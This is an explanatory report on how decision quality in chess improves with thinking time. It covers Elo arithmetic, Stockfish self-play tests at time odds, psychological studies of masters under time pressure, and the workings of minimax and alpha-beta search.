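# How Decision Quality Scales with Thinking Time in Chess Engines and Human Experts

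## How decision quality and thinking time are measured

Psychologists, doctors and computer scientists have all studied how much better a person's or a program's decisions become with more time, but chess has produced the most exact measurements. Tournament players use clocks, every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss, and a rating system turns those results into numbers. Chess engines are programs that choose moves by searching through possible continuations. A tester can have two copies of the same engine play each other thousands of times, with one copy given twice as much time, which nobody can do with people.

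Such an experiment measures a fixed decision-maker, meaning a person, program or model whose knowledge and methods stay the same while its thinking time varies. If this decision-maker became ten times faster, it could give the same answer in six minutes instead of an hour, or it could use the full hour to do what used to be ten hours of thinking. It could also answer after half an hour, with what used to be five hours of thinking. The value of giving the same answer sooner depends on how much anyone gains from having it early. The evidence from chess is about using the full hour to try to reach a better decision.

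Giving a chess engine more time has nearly the same effect as running it on a faster computer, since the program examines the same positions either way. Researchers can't speed up a human brain, so they give people more time instead. This is a less exact substitute, because a person who thinks for ten hours gets tired and forgets things, while someone who could do the same thinking in one hour might not.

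### Elo ratings and expected scores

Chess organisations express playing strength as an Elo rating, named after Arpad Elo, who devised the system. The scale has no natural zero, and only differences on it carry meaning. Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, reduces the system to one axiom: a given difference in rating corresponds to a given share of the points over a series of games. A win counts 1, a draw 0.5 and a loss 0. If one player stands d points above another, that player's expected score per game is

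E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

When d = 0, E is 0.5. When d = 200, the power of ten is 10^(−0.5), or about 0.316, so E is 1/1.316, or about 0.76.

| Rating gap d | Expected score E | Points from 100 games |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 30 | 0.543 | 54 |
| 70 | 0.599 | 60 |
| 100 | 0.640 | 64 |
| 200 | 0.760 | 76 |
| 400 | 0.909 | 91 |

The conversion table in the International Chess Federation's rating regulations (FIDE, 2023) matches these values to two decimals for rating differences up to 200 points, and gives 0.92 at 400. An expected score differs from the chance of winning because it counts each draw as half a point. A player who scores 64 points from 100 games may have won 64 and lost 36, or won 28 and drawn 72.

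The formula predicts the results of real games fairly well. Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, compared its predictions with about 2.1 million games between people rated at least 2000. The formula omits the advantage of moving first, worth about 35 rating points, and this caused the largest error. Berg also found that weaker players do slightly better against much stronger ones than the formula predicts, while weaker engines do worse than it predicts. Engine testers remove the first-move advantage by having each engine play every opening once with each colour.

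To measure how much extra time helps a program, a tester solves the formula for the rating difference, d = 400·log10(E/(1−E)), where E is the share of points scored. If the copy with double time scores 60% against the other copy, it is about 70 rating points stronger, which is the program's gain per doubling at that speed.

### What a tenfold speedup is worth

The simplest assumption about time is that every doubling adds the same number of rating points. These are steady returns, and as an equation they read

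R(t) = a + b·log2(t)

Here t is the thinking time, a is the rating at one unit of time and b is the gain per doubling. Even when b is constant, each extra minute adds less than the one before. With b = 70, going from 5 minutes to 10 adds 70 points, an average of 14 per extra minute. Going from 60 minutes to 120 also adds 70 points, but that is only about 1.2 per extra minute. In this report, "diminishing returns" means only that b itself falls as t grows.

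A tenfold speedup is log2(10), or about 3.3 doublings. Its worth depends entirely on b:

| Gain per doubling b | Gain from ten times the time | Expected score against the slower self |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 332 | 0.87 |
| 70 | 233 | 0.79 |
| 30 | 100 | 0.64 |

The two upper rows correspond to measured engines. *Stockfish 8*, a forum thread by the tester fastgm, gives figures of about 93 to 101 points per doubling of thinking time in games of a few minutes between copies of one program. (Stockfish is a free, open-source engine that has been among the strongest for years.) A later test in *Useful data*, a collection of results that the Stockfish project maintains, gave 218 points for eight times the time, or about 73 per doubling. The bottom row describes a thinker for whom extra time has lost most of its value. A thinker with b = 100 needs four times as long to gain 200 points, while one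 with b = 30 needs about a hundred times as long.

### Blitz, rapid and classical chess

A time control is the rule that fixes how long each player has. Many controls include an increment, a few seconds added to a player's clock for every move. To compare time controls, FIDE assumes a 60-move game, so each second of increment counts as one extra minute. FIDE (2024) sets the limits for faster games in its rapid and blitz regulations. In classical chess, which FIDE calls standard, each player must have at least 120 minutes if either is rated 2400 or higher, 90 if either is rated 1800 or higher, and 60 if both are rated below 1800.

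| Time control | Minutes per player over 60 moves | Example | Doublings above 5 minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Blitz | more than 3, at most 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Rapid | more than 10, less than 60 | 25 | 2.3 |
| Classical | at least 60, 90 or 120 | 120 | 4.6 |

In rapid chess, for example, FIDE (2025) prescribes 15 minutes plus 10 seconds a move for the World Rapid Championship. A master who moves from five-minute blitz to two-hour classical chess has 24 times as long to think, or about 4.6 doublings. The range from one-minute online games to two-hour classical chess is nearly seven doublings. The boundary of classical chess has recently shifted, because for 2026 FIDE allows approved major events played at 45 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, or 75 minutes for a 60-move game, to count towards standard ratings.

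Engine testers use far shorter time controls and write them in seconds, so "60+0.6" means one minute for the game plus 0.6 seconds per move.

FIDE does not rate games in which the two players have different amounts of time. Official human results therefore include no matches at time odds, where one side has a stated multiple of the other's time, though such matches are routine for engines. Researchers need other kinds of evidence to measure how much people gain from more time.

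### Measures of quality

Game results are the most direct measure of decision quality, because players are trying to win. But a game of forty moves yields only one result, which also depends on the opponent. A human professional may play fifty games in a year. If about a third of those are draws, the resulting rating estimate is uncertain by roughly 80 points in either direction, which is more than most doublings of thinking time add. Engine testers reduce this uncertainty by playing many more games, usually tens of thousands, according to the Stockfish project's guide to its evaluations.

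Judging the moves themselves gives a much larger sample. The fifty games contain perhaps 1,500 important decisions, as Regan (2012) points out in *Intrinsic Ratings Compendium*, and an engine much stronger than the player can assess each one. The crudest method is to count how often the player chose the engine's first choice. *A Comparative Review of Skill Assessment*, by Haworth, Biswas and Regan, lists the problems with this: a forced move counts as agreement though it reveals nothing about skill, and a move exactly as good as the engine's counts as a miss. Accepting all equally good moves easily fixes the second problem, but the first is harder to fix. In a game from 1889, 26 consecutive moves by a player named Weiss matched the best that Stockfish could find, and a fuller analysis attributed this to unusually forcing positions.

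Centipawn loss measures how bad a mistake was by the difference in value between the engine's preferred move and the move played, in hundredths of a pawn. Researchers usually average it over many moves. The result depends on the engine used, since engines disagree about the value of a position and none is infallible. In Stockfish, an advantage of 1.00 used to mean roughly one pawn, but since the project rescaled its evaluations it means a 50% chance of winning against an equal opponent. Errors are also larger when one side is well ahead, partly because a winning player may choose a safe move over the best one. Regan corrects for this with a logarithmic scale, on which losing half a pawn from an advantage of half a pawn counts about three times as much as losing it from an advantage of three pawns.

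The blunder rate is the share of moves whose loss exceeds a chosen threshold. It is easy to understand and captures the mistakes that decide games between amateurs, but it misses the small inaccuracies that separate one grandmaster from another. Rates from different websites may also differ, because Stockfish does not label moves as blunders and websites use their own rules to do so.

The most elaborate measure is the intrinsic performance rating, which Regan and Haworth, in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, developed to express the quality of moves on the Elo scale without using results. An engine first values every reasonable move in each position the player faced. A statistical model then finds the two numbers that best reproduce the player's choices. One, sensitivity, reflects how well the player notices small differences in value, and the other, consistency, how reliably the player avoids poor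 moves. With those two numbers the model projects the average error the player would make on a fixed set of positions from world championship games. A straight line converts the error to a rating:

intrinsic performance rating = 3571 − 15413 × average error

In Regan's calibration, players rated 2700 had a projected error of 0.0572 in scaled pawns, and players rated 2200 had 0.0883. Because the model considers the alternatives in each position, a string of forced moves no longer inflates the result. The model still relies on comparison with one engine, Rybka 3, and it measures accuracy better than the difficulty of the problems a player sets the opponent. Regan estimated the rating of the computer Deep Blue in its 1997 match against Garry Kasparov at 2850, plus or minus 190, based on 205 moves. An uncertainty that large could hide the effect of two or three doublings of thinking time, so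 the measure works best on large collections of games.

### Why separate ratings cannot be subtracted

FIDE keeps separate rating lists for classical, rapid and blitz chess, but the difference between a player's ratings doesn't measure how much quality the player loses at speed. Each rating reflects results against opponents who had the same amount of time, so if everyone's moves became worse by the same amount, no rating would change. For example, Lichess' *FIDE players* table lists the Australian grandmaster Zhao Zong-Yuan at 2435 in classical chess and 2553 in blitz. Subtracting one from the other would imply that he plays 118 points better with a fraction of the time. FIDE's procedure also helps to keep the lists at similar levels, because players without a rapid or blitz rating enter those lists with a rating based on their classical one.

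Measures based on the moves played can detect a decline shared by all players, which ratings do not show. For example, Haworth and colleagues found that sixty players in the 2013 World Blitz Championship, with an average rating of 2611, played below the level of a 2200-rated player in classical chess.

Engine rating lists have the same problem. In the forum thread *Real engine ELO*, De Billoëz (2026) asked why Stockfish 17.1 had almost 3800 points on a blitz list but only 3600 on the same testers' rapid list. John Kominek, who runs large engine tests as a hobby, replied that neither number is wrong. The lists are unconnected pools, each with its own reference point. A rating difference between them is meaningful only if players from one pool play against players from the other. Self-play matches at time odds are so useful because the fast and slow copies of the engine play each other directly.

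### How draws compress the scale

A self-play match has a weakness of its own when both copies are strong. Perfect play from the starting position almost certainly leads to a draw, and once a player can hold the draw in some fraction of games, no opponent can pull far ahead. Suppose the weaker side always draws a fraction D of the games and loses the others. It scores D/2, and the Elo formula then limits the gap to

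largest gap = 400·log10((2 − D)/D)

For D = 0.02 this is 798 points. Regan uses this case to argue that perfect play has a rating under 3600 if a 2800 player can draw one game in fifty against anyone. The limit falls to 191 points if half the games are drawn, and to 35 if nine in ten are. In actual games, Berg found draws in 35% to 55% of those between equally rated people and 46% to 84% of those between equal engines, with the share rising as the players got stronger.

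The Stockfish guide gives the example of a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws. One engine is clearly better, but its score of 58.5% corresponds to a lead of only 60 points. The decisive games alone would give about 390. Testers can counteract this effect of draws by starting from openings in which one side already has a clear advantage. *Useful data* compares Stockfish 17 with Stockfish 14 at one minute a game. On the same hardware, the newer version was 164 points stronger from unbalanced openings and 72 points stronger from ordinary ones. Gains per doubling from two experiments are therefore comparable only if the openings produced draws at similar rates.

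A falling gain per doubling may therefore mean that extra time is improving the moves less and less, or that the moves are still improving but the slower copy draws anyway. In a 2023 experiment, Kominek gave several versions of Stockfish increasingly large search budgets and played each version mostly against itself. The ratings of versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while those of versions 12 to 15.1 flattened near 3600. The newer versions had learned to secure draws from part of the opening set, and Kominek had no doubt that they would crush the older ones at equal budgets.

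### Serial time, parallel copies and better thinkers

More serial time means that one thinker follows a continuous line of thought for longer. People often treat it as interchangeable with more copies working at once or with a better thinker. The Stockfish tests make it possible to measure the effects of all three on the same scale.

Starting from one minute a game, giving Stockfish eight times as long on a single thread (one stream of computation on a processor) added 218 points. Keeping the time at one minute and running eight threads added 179. If each doubling of time adds the same number of points over that range, running eight threads was equivalent to giving one thread about five and a half times as long. Using more threads instead of more time loses less strength in longer games. fastgm played 3,000 games between one thread with five minutes and two threads with half as long, and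 the single thread came out only 6 points ahead. Kai Laskos, another forum member, calculated that using two threads was equivalent to giving one thread 1.91 times as long. For four threads, the figure was 3.52, based on a second match.

Engine threads are well suited to parallel work because they share a table of the positions they have already examined. Eight identical copies of a deterministic program that never communicated would all choose the same move, so seven of them would add nothing. How closely eight human experts, or eight copies of an AI system, resemble the threads depends on how they divide the problem and share what they find.

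Ratings of the best chess computer by year can't be used to measure the gain per doubling of thinking time, because they reflect better programs as well as faster processors. The Stockfish project estimates that to match Stockfish 17, Stockfish 14 needs about 6 times as long when the newer version has ten seconds a game, and about 16 times as long when it has a minute. A few years of programming therefore helped as much as two and a half to four doublings of thinking time, and helped more at the slower speed, where extra time improved the old program less. Regan cites an even more lopsided contest, in which an engine on a smartphone easily beat a program that was ten years older and ran on hardware fifty times faster.

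## 1946 to 2012: do chess masters choose by recognition or by calculation?

Newer engines can make up for slower hardware because they contain more chess knowledge and waste less of their search. Since the 1940s, psychologists have asked whether masters beat amateurs for a similar reason. Masters might calculate further ahead, or they might recognise within seconds which moves deserve attention because they have seen thousands of similar positions. Calculation is slow, so masters who depend on it should play much worse in a hurry, while those who depend on recognition should lose little.

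### De Groot's experiment and the theory of chunks

The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot started this debate in 1946. He showed players an unfamiliar position and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. He mainly compared five world-class grandmasters with five "experts", which in chess means strong amateurs rated about 2000 to 2200. According to *Expertise in Chess* (Gobet and Charness, 2006), the two groups looked about equally far ahead and examined similar numbers of positions and candidate moves, but the grandmasters chose better moves and chose them sooner. Hardly anyone examined more than a hundred positions. *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess* (Gobet, 2003) recalls de Groot's remark that the world champion Max Euwe understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes, which is 180 times as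 long, or about seven and a half doublings.

The psychologist Dennis Holding later objected that de Groot could have missed a real difference in depth because he tested so few players. *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited* (Gobet, 1998) therefore analysed a larger repetition of the experiment. Forty-eight Swiss players, twelve at each of four levels, had up to half an hour to find the best move in one of de Groot's positions.

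| Level | Average rating | Positions examined | Average depth in plies | First moves considered | Minutes spent on orientation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Masters | 2317 | 58.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 1.1 |
| Experts | 2101 | 58.3 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 2.3 |
| Class A | 1903 | 56.8 | 3.7 | 6.5 | 1.6 |
| Class B | 1699 | 33.9 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 4.2 |

Holding was partly right, since average search depth rose by about 0.6 plies (a ply is one move by one side) for every 200 rating points. But masters examined no more positions than class A players rated 400 points lower, and their longest lines were hardly longer than anyone else's. They differed in considering half as many first moves. A class A player calculated the deepest line, at 23 plies. Gobet suggests that the player couldn't judge the positions along the way and had to keep calculating until he reached an endgame simple enough to understand.

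Gobet also checked how far differences in search explained why stronger players chose better moves. Ratings accounted for 29% of the variation in move quality, and still accounted for 18% after he controlled for search depth and the number of positions examined. Much of the stronger players' advantage therefore came from something other than the amount they searched, at least in this one position.

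In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon proposed that chess masters find good moves after little search because they recognise familiar groups of pieces, which they called chunks. Each chunk in long-term memory could bring to mind a likely move, a plan or a judgement about who stood better. Chunks also explained masters' memory for positions. De Groot had already found that strong players could rebuild a position from memory far better than weak ones after seeing it for a few seconds. When Chase and Simon scattered the pieces at random, most of this advantage disappeared, so it evidently did not come from better memory in general. Simon and a colleague estimated that a master needs 10,000 to 100,000 chunks, and later computer simulations gave a figure of 300,000 or more for a grandmaster.

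Holding gave recognition much less weight. He thought stronger players won mainly by searching more and judging the resulting positions better. Both sides accepted that masters use both processes, so an experiment could only show which mattered more. Limiting thinking time seemed a good test because it should interfere with calculation and leave recognition mostly intact. If recognition matters more, a master's play should suffer little under time pressure, and less than an amateur's. Nobody said in advance how many rating points or extra mistakes would count as "little", and much of the later argument was about that.

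### Hurried masters and Kasparov's exhibitions

Calderwood, Klein and Crandall published the first well-known test in 1988. Three masters and three class B players played blitz games, at about five seconds a move, and slower games with 90 minutes for 40 moves, or about 27 times as long per move. Human experts graded the moves. The class B players' moves were worse in blitz, while the masters' moves seemed as good as in the slower games, and the researchers concluded that slow calculation contributed little to a master's play.

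Six players is a small sample, but the grading was a bigger problem. Vidulich and Tsang (2026), in *Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise*, point out that in the slower games the graders rated the masters' moves no higher than those of the class B players. A master is rated at least 400 points above a class B player and should score about 91 points in 100 games against one. Graders who missed a difference that large could easily have missed a drop of one or two hundred rating points when the masters had to hurry.

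Game results avoid this problem. Gobet and Simon (1996), in *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search*, examined matches in which world champion Garry Kasparov played four to eight masters and grandmasters at the same time. His results corresponded to a rating of 2646, compared with 2750 in ordinary tournaments. Gobet and Simon considered this decline slight given how little time he had to look ahead, and took it as evidence that masters rely on recognition.

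In 2000 the psychologist G. Daniel Lassiter disputed that a loss of about 100 points was small. By the Elo formula, the Kasparov of ordinary tournaments would have scored about 65% against the Kasparov of the exhibitions. According to Vidulich and Tsang, van Harreveld and colleagues calculated that the decline would have taken him from first in the world rankings to around sixtieth, whereas Gobet and Charness write that he still performed like one of the six best players. The placing depends on which year's list is used. *Does Playing Blindfold Chess Reduce the Quality of Game* (Jeremic, Vukmirovic and Radojicic, 2010) gives the average rating of the top hundred players in July 2000 as 2644, so the lower placing is closer on that list. But leading players have such similar ratings that a modest loss of points moves a player down many places, so the number of points lost is a better guide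 than the ranking.

If Kasparov divided his thinking time evenly, each game got between a quarter and an eighth of it, which is two or three halvings. A loss of 104 points then amounts to 35 to 52 points per halving. Gobet later added four more matches and found a median performance of 2682, which would lower the estimate to 23 to 34 points. Both estimates are well below the 70 to 100 points that Stockfish gained per doubling in short games, so they give some support to the view that masters choose by recognition. But they are very rough, because the middle half of Kasparov's match performances spanned about 200 points, and switching between boards may have hurt his play in ways unrelated to the lost time.

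### Grandmaster blunders at different speeds

Chabris and Hearst (2003) used a chess program instead of human graders to evaluate the moves themselves. They took six years of games from the Monaco tournament, where leading grandmasters played each other once in a rapid game, at under 30 seconds a move on average, and once in a blindfold game at a similar speed, without seeing the pieces. They also included classical games between the same players, at about three minutes a move. A move counted as a blunder if it was at least 1.5 pawns worse than the program's choice.

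Jeremic and colleagues later used a stronger engine, Rybka 3, to analyse the same rapid and blindfold games and those from six more years of the tournament. They did not make a new comparison with classical games because they saw no good way to choose one game from the many these players had played.

| Blunders per 1,000 moves | Classical | Rapid | Blindfold |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1993–1998, Chabris and Hearst | 5.02 | 6.85 | 7.63 |
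| 1993–1998, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 7.21 | 9.02 |
| 2002–2007, Jeremic and colleagues | – | 5.84 | 8.42 |

In their original analysis, Chabris and Hearst found that grandmasters blundered about once in 200 moves in classical games and once in 146 moves in rapid games. The blunders in rapid games were also about half a pawn larger on average. The pattern held when Chabris and Hearst counted only the worst mistakes, of three, six or nine pawns. They called the decline in quality "definite and substantial" and argued that it contradicted the view that recognition matters more than search.

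In an unpublished reply, Gobet accepts the numbers but disputes the interpretation. The grandmasters had less than a sixth of the time, yet their blunders rose by only 36.5%, or less than 0.2 percentage points as a share of all moves. He argues that if their skill depended mainly on search, cutting it by a factor of six should have hurt their play far more. He adds that one can't call the increase large or small without knowing how often weaker players blunder. He also criticises Chabris and Hearst for treating every move as statistically independent, since one blunder may lead to another and a few players may have made most of the blunders.

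Gobet is right that "substantial" needs a standard of comparison, but his argument about search overestimates how much a reduction in search should harm play. The number of possible continuations multiplies with every ply. Gobet and Charness estimate that a master narrows the choice to three or four plausible moves at each turn. A player who examined all of those moves would lose only about one and a half plies of depth if they could examine only a sixth as many positions. Even a player who relied entirely on search might therefore blunder only modestly more often, so a modest increase in blunders is weak evidence for recognition.

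In a 40-move game, the difference between 5.02 and 6.85 blunders per 1,000 moves is about 0.07 extra blunders for each player. If each extra blunder loses half a point, the player scores about 0.04 points less per game, equivalent to roughly 25 rating points. This rough estimate leaves out every mistake smaller than 1.5 pawns. Gobet observes that top players lose more games through an accumulation of small errors than through blunders, which suggests that the blunder count understates what they lose by hurrying.

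Vidulich and Tsang counted the small errors too. They used two tournaments in Wijk aan Zee, Netherlands, in 1998 and 1999, where twenty grandmasters with an average rating of 2671 played both classical chess and blitz. This gave 104 pairs of games in which the same two players met at both speeds. Vidulich and Tsang used the engine Fritz to evaluate each move, then added up every loss and divided by the number of moves.

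| | Classical, about 3 minutes a move | Blitz, about 7.5 seconds a move |
|---|---:|---:|
| Share of moves with an error | 20% | 27% |
| Average size of an error, in pawns | 0.98 | 1.45 |
| Average loss per move, in pawns | 0.20 | 0.38 |

The average loss nearly doubled, and it rose for eighteen of the twenty players, so a few careless players can't explain the result. Vidulich and Tsang also avoided the statistical fault that Gobet had found in the earlier work, because they compared each player's averages at the two speeds. The two sets of results agree fairly well when compared per halving of thinking time. Classical players at Wijk aan Zee had 24 times as long as blitz players, or 4.6 doublings. If each halving had the same proportional effect, it raised the average loss by about 15%. On the same assumption, each halving in the Monaco data raised the number of blunders by about 13%. The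 measures differ, so the agreement may be partly luck.

Blunders in the Monaco rapid games fell by about a fifth between the two periods. The later players were stronger, with an average rating of 2730 in 2007 compared with 2634 in 1993, although ratings had also risen among leading players generally. Jeremic, a grandmaster, and colleagues think the main reason was practice. Around 2000, FIDE shortened classical games from six or seven hours to about four, and professionals had to learn to decide faster. If so, how much hurrying harms a person's decisions depends partly on their training, and the same players measured ten years apart can't be treated as unchanged, as two copies of an engine can.

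### Why quick moves can look better than slow ones

Comparing the quick and slow moves within ordinary games can make longer thinking appear to increase error when it actually reduces it. Vidulich and Tsang also collected the time spent on each move in eleven world championship matches between players from Botvinnik to Kasparov. Each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. For most of the game, moves that took less than a minute contained less error on average than moves that took longer. The players moved quickly when the right move was obvious and slowed down when it wasn't, so their slow moves came in harder positions.

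The pattern reversed from move 36 to move 40, as the clock ran down. Players who might have preferred to think had to move at once, and the error on their quick moves rose sharply. After move 40 they received more time, slowed down again and made fewer and smaller mistakes. Quick moves made with no more than five minutes left were also worse than quick moves made with time to spare. So champions can often tell when intuition is enough, but they play worse when a shortage of time forces them to rely on it. In Gobet's Swiss experiment, too, players who took longer over the position found slightly worse moves, presumably because those who saw the solution early had no reason to keep thinking.

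### Rank order and absolute level

Evidence from blitz chess seemed to favour recognition strongly. In *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, Burns (2004) compared results from three sets of blitz tournaments with the players' ratings in slow chess. Players had five minutes for the whole game, less than 5% of the normal time, yet they finished in roughly the order of their ratings. Blitz performance accounted for 64% to 81% of the variance in rating (correlations of 0.8 to 0.9). Burns concluded that differences in skill rest largely on fast processes, but added that search is "undoubtedly important". A press release on the research, Innovations Report's *Chess masters are quick on the trigger*, omitted this caveat and suggested that split-second intuitions are what make someone a master.

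The correlation, like a separate blitz rating, depends only on how players compare with one another, so it does not show how much worse anyone plays in blitz. Two hypothetical outcomes illustrate this, with five players measured on the same scale of move quality at both speeds.

| Player | Classical strength | Blitz strength, if everyone loses 300 points | Blitz strength, if losses are small but uneven |
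|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anna | 2600 | 2300 | 2530 |
| Boris | 2580 | 2280 | 2560 |
| Carla | 2560 | 2260 | 2500 |
| David | 2540 | 2240 | 2540 |
| Elena | 2520 | 2220 | 2510 |
| Average loss | | 300 | 32 |
| Rank correlation with classical strength | | 1.0 | 0.3 |
| Variance in rank explained | | 100% | 9% |

If everyone loses 300 points, Anna still finishes first and Elena last, so the correlation is perfect, just as it would be if nobody lost anything. If the losses average only 32 points but vary between players, the order changes and the correlation nearly disappears. A high correlation is therefore compatible with any average loss, and a low one does not prove that time matters much.

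Something close to the 300-point case happens in real tournaments. Haworth and colleagues estimate that the players in the 2013 World Blitz Championship lost more than 400 points of quality. The favourites still tended to beat the others.

Burns's result shows that most of what makes one player better than another at three minutes a move is still present at seven seconds. Vidulich and Tsang object that blitz leaves 19% to 36% of the variance unexplained, but luck in a short tournament would account for part of that. A stronger objection is that the same people may be good at both recognition and calculation. A player with a large store of patterns probably also calculates faster and more accurately, so blitz results would predict classical results even if calculation decided most classical games. Blitz also leaves time for some calculation, because a player who averages 7.5 seconds a move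 can make ten moves almost instantly and spend a minute on the eleventh.

Burns also predicted that a shortage of time should narrow the differences between players by limiting what the better ones can do, but that this effect should be smaller among strong players, who depend more on recognition. His data also supported this prediction. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, tested the same idea on games played at several speeds on an online chess server and on world championship matches. In both, differences in skill predicted the result less well as the time became shorter. They found no sign that strong players were less affected, and concluded that slow processes matter at least as much to strong players as to weak ones.

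Their method can detect whether hurrying weakens one player more than another. For example, a player 200 points stronger than an opponent should score 76%. If hurrying weakens the stronger player by 300 points and the weaker one by 250, the difference shrinks to 150 and the expected score to 70%. But losses of 60 and 10 points would give the same result. So neither the correlation nor the narrower gap shows how much quality both players have lost.

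The finding may not even show that time pressure hurts strong players more. In *The Effects of Time Pressure on Skill*, a discussion among Go players, the forum member ez4u (2011) points to the paper's observation that blunders become more common in blitz. Weak players blunder often at any speed, so the same number of extra blunders makes a bigger relative difference to a strong player. Blunders also make results more erratic, and when chance decides more games, the stronger player's score moves towards 50%. The finding still counts against the simplest version of the recognition theory, in which the gap should grow under time pressure because masters keep their standard while amateurs play much worse.

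### First ideas and considered moves

Moxley and colleagues (2012) measured the value of thinking without comparing two kinds of game. They gave players five minutes for each tactical position and asked them to think aloud. A chess program then assessed the first move each player mentioned and the move the player finally chose. Because both moves came from the same person looking at the same position, differences between players or positions could not distort the result.

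The final moves were clearly better than the first ones, especially in difficult positions. This was true of both the stronger players (average rating 2194) and the weaker ones (1836). They kept their first idea less than half the time.

| Share of final moves that matched the first move mentioned | Easy positions | Difficult positions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Stronger players | 73% | 22% |
| Weaker players | 50% | 25% |

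In easy positions, the stronger players' first thoughts were often good enough to keep, but in difficult ones they changed their minds about as often as the weaker players did. Their greater skill had thus improved their intuition in easy positions, but they still needed to think in hard ones.

The experiment may exaggerate the benefit of thinking, because the first move players mentioned may not be the one they would have played if they had to answer immediately. They knew they had five minutes and could begin with a move they merely found interesting. The stronger group was also several hundred rating points below grandmaster level, and all the positions were tactical, meaning that a precise sequence of moves decided the outcome. Calculation helps more in such positions than in those that call for a general plan.

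A later experiment suggests that the type of position matters a good deal. Raab and colleagues (*Journal of Expertise*) found that intuitive choices were no worse overall than deliberate ones, but that players were especially vulnerable in tactical positions under time pressure. The first move that came to mind was reliably good only for stronger players. Both results fit the view that players find good moves by recognition in familiar situations, and that more thinking time helps mainly when a concrete detail can prove the first impression wrong.

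### What each camp could claim by 2012

The best evidence for recognition came from two studies that did not rely on hurried games. Charness, Reingold and colleagues recorded the eye movements of players choosing a move. Within the first five glances, experts were already looking more often than weaker players at the squares that mattered. Those glances took little more than a second, which is too short to calculate much. Charness also followed a Canadian player for nine years. The player's rating rose from about 1600 to 2300 with no significant increase in how deeply he searched.

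If patterns decide which moves a player considers, extra time won't help when the right pattern is missing. In *Errare humanum est*, a chapter about mistakes in chess, Gobet (2018) quotes the world champion Tigran Petrosian as saying that a strong master who does not see a threat at once won't notice it even after twenty or thirty minutes. This is a player's opinion, and the Moxley experiment shows that it doesn't hold in every case. But the psychologist Pertti Saariluoma found something similar when he gave strong players positions with two routes to checkmate. They tended to choose the familiar one and miss the shorter one. This limits what more time can do for a given player, who may spend it examining the wrong moves more thoroughly.

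Advocates of search could cite an experiment in which recognition could contribute little. Holding and Reynolds (1982) showed players partly random positions for eight seconds. Stronger players did not remember the positions or initially evaluate them any better than weaker players did, but they chose better moves after a few minutes of thought. Schultetus and Charness (1999) repeated the experiment and tested memory again at the end, when the stronger players did remember more. They inferred that these players had built new patterns while thinking, and counted the result as evidence for recognition. Even if they were right, the players needed several minutes to build those patterns.

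Grandmasters also behave as if thinking time is valuable. In the world championship matches that Vidulich and Tsang studied, players spent over six minutes a move between moves 11 and 20, so they had under two minutes a move left just before move 40. Gobet, a former member of the Swiss national team, considers this reasonable in some games, because a poor decision at a critical moment can do more harm than rushing the later moves. He adds that other players run short of time because they can't make up their minds.

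By then the two sides disagreed less than their arguments suggested. In his reply to Chabris and Hearst, Gobet wrote that nobody disputed the need to combine recognition with search, and that Chase and Simon had always assumed that recognition continues during search. A player who imagines a position three plies ahead recognises patterns in it, as in the position on the board, and those patterns suggest the next move to examine. Gobet had built this idea into a computer model called SEARCH, in which imagining a move takes two seconds and evaluating a position by rules of thumb takes ten. In a version with a grandmaster's store of 150,000 chunks, memory supplied 85% of the moves considered during look-ahead, and rules of thumb supplied the rest.

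On this account, hurrying interferes with both processes, because a player with less time examines fewer imagined positions and so has fewer chances to recognise anything. Time pressure therefore can't cleanly separate recognition from calculation, which is why thirty years of such experiments did not settle the dispute. Chabris and Hearst thought the question of which process dominates was "currently unresolvable and perhaps fruitless". The experiments are more useful for measuring how much decision quality falls when players have less time, since that measurement is valid whichever process causes the loss.

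*Response time in rapid chess* (Sigman and colleagues, 2010) calls it overly simplistic to reduce chess expertise to speed. It cites evidence that stronger players search more deeply, that skill is less closely linked to results in fast games, and that grandmasters blunder when hurried. Researchers on both sides accepted that even the best players make worse moves when they have much less time, and that a strong player's quick judgement is still far better than a weak player's. They disagreed about whether the loss in move quality was large. Most of the studies had compared only two speeds, so they could not show whether each further doubling of a master's time improves the moves as much as the one before.

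## 1978 to 2013: chess engines play copies of themselves

A program can play at any number of speeds, so computer scientists could test a series of doublings in computing power. In the early 1980s, each doubling seemed to add about 100 rating points. The gain actually shrinks as computing power grows, but no one played enough games to show this until 2000.

### How an engine turns time into depth

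Engines of this period had two main parts, an evaluation function and a search. The evaluation function scored a position without looking ahead, mainly by counting the pieces and adjusting for things like king safety. The search generated future positions, applied the evaluation function to the last ones it reached, and worked backwards from their scores to choose a move.

The engine works backwards from the positions at the end of its search, using a rule called minimax. Suppose White is to move and the engine looks two plies ahead. For each White move, the engine assumes Black will choose the reply with the lowest score for White. It then plays the move for which that lowest score is highest. In a deeper search, it takes the highest score wherever White is to move and the lowest wherever Black is. Looking further ahead helps because the search finds captures, threats and checkmates that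 the evaluation function misses.

The number of positions quickly becomes too large to search in full. With 30 legal moves at each turn, there are 900 possible positions after two plies, 810,000 after four and about 656 billion after eight. Alpha-beta search avoids most of this work without changing the result. Suppose the engine has found that move A leaves White 0.3 pawns ahead against the best defence. It then examines move B, and the first reply it checks wins a knight for Black, leaving White three pawns behind. Black may have an even better reply, but B is already worse than A, so the engine skips the other 29 replies and everything that could follow them, which programmers call a cutoff.

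Cutoffs come soonest when the engine examines the best moves first. If it always did so, the number of final positions it had to evaluate would be

N = m^⌈d/2⌉ + m^⌊d/2⌋ − 1

where m is the number of legal moves, d is the depth in plies, and the brackets mean rounding up and rounding down. For m = 30 and d = 8, N is about 1.6 million instead of 656 billion. Each extra ply then multiplies the work by the square root of 30 on average, or about 5.5. This multiplier is the engine's branching factor.

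Iterative deepening gives an engine a good guess at the best move before it searches deeper. The engine searches one ply deep, then two, then three, each time starting with the move that came out best in the previous search. The repetition adds little time. If every search takes 5.5 times as long as the one before it, all the earlier searches together take only about 22% as long as the last. The engine also has a move ready whenever its time runs out.

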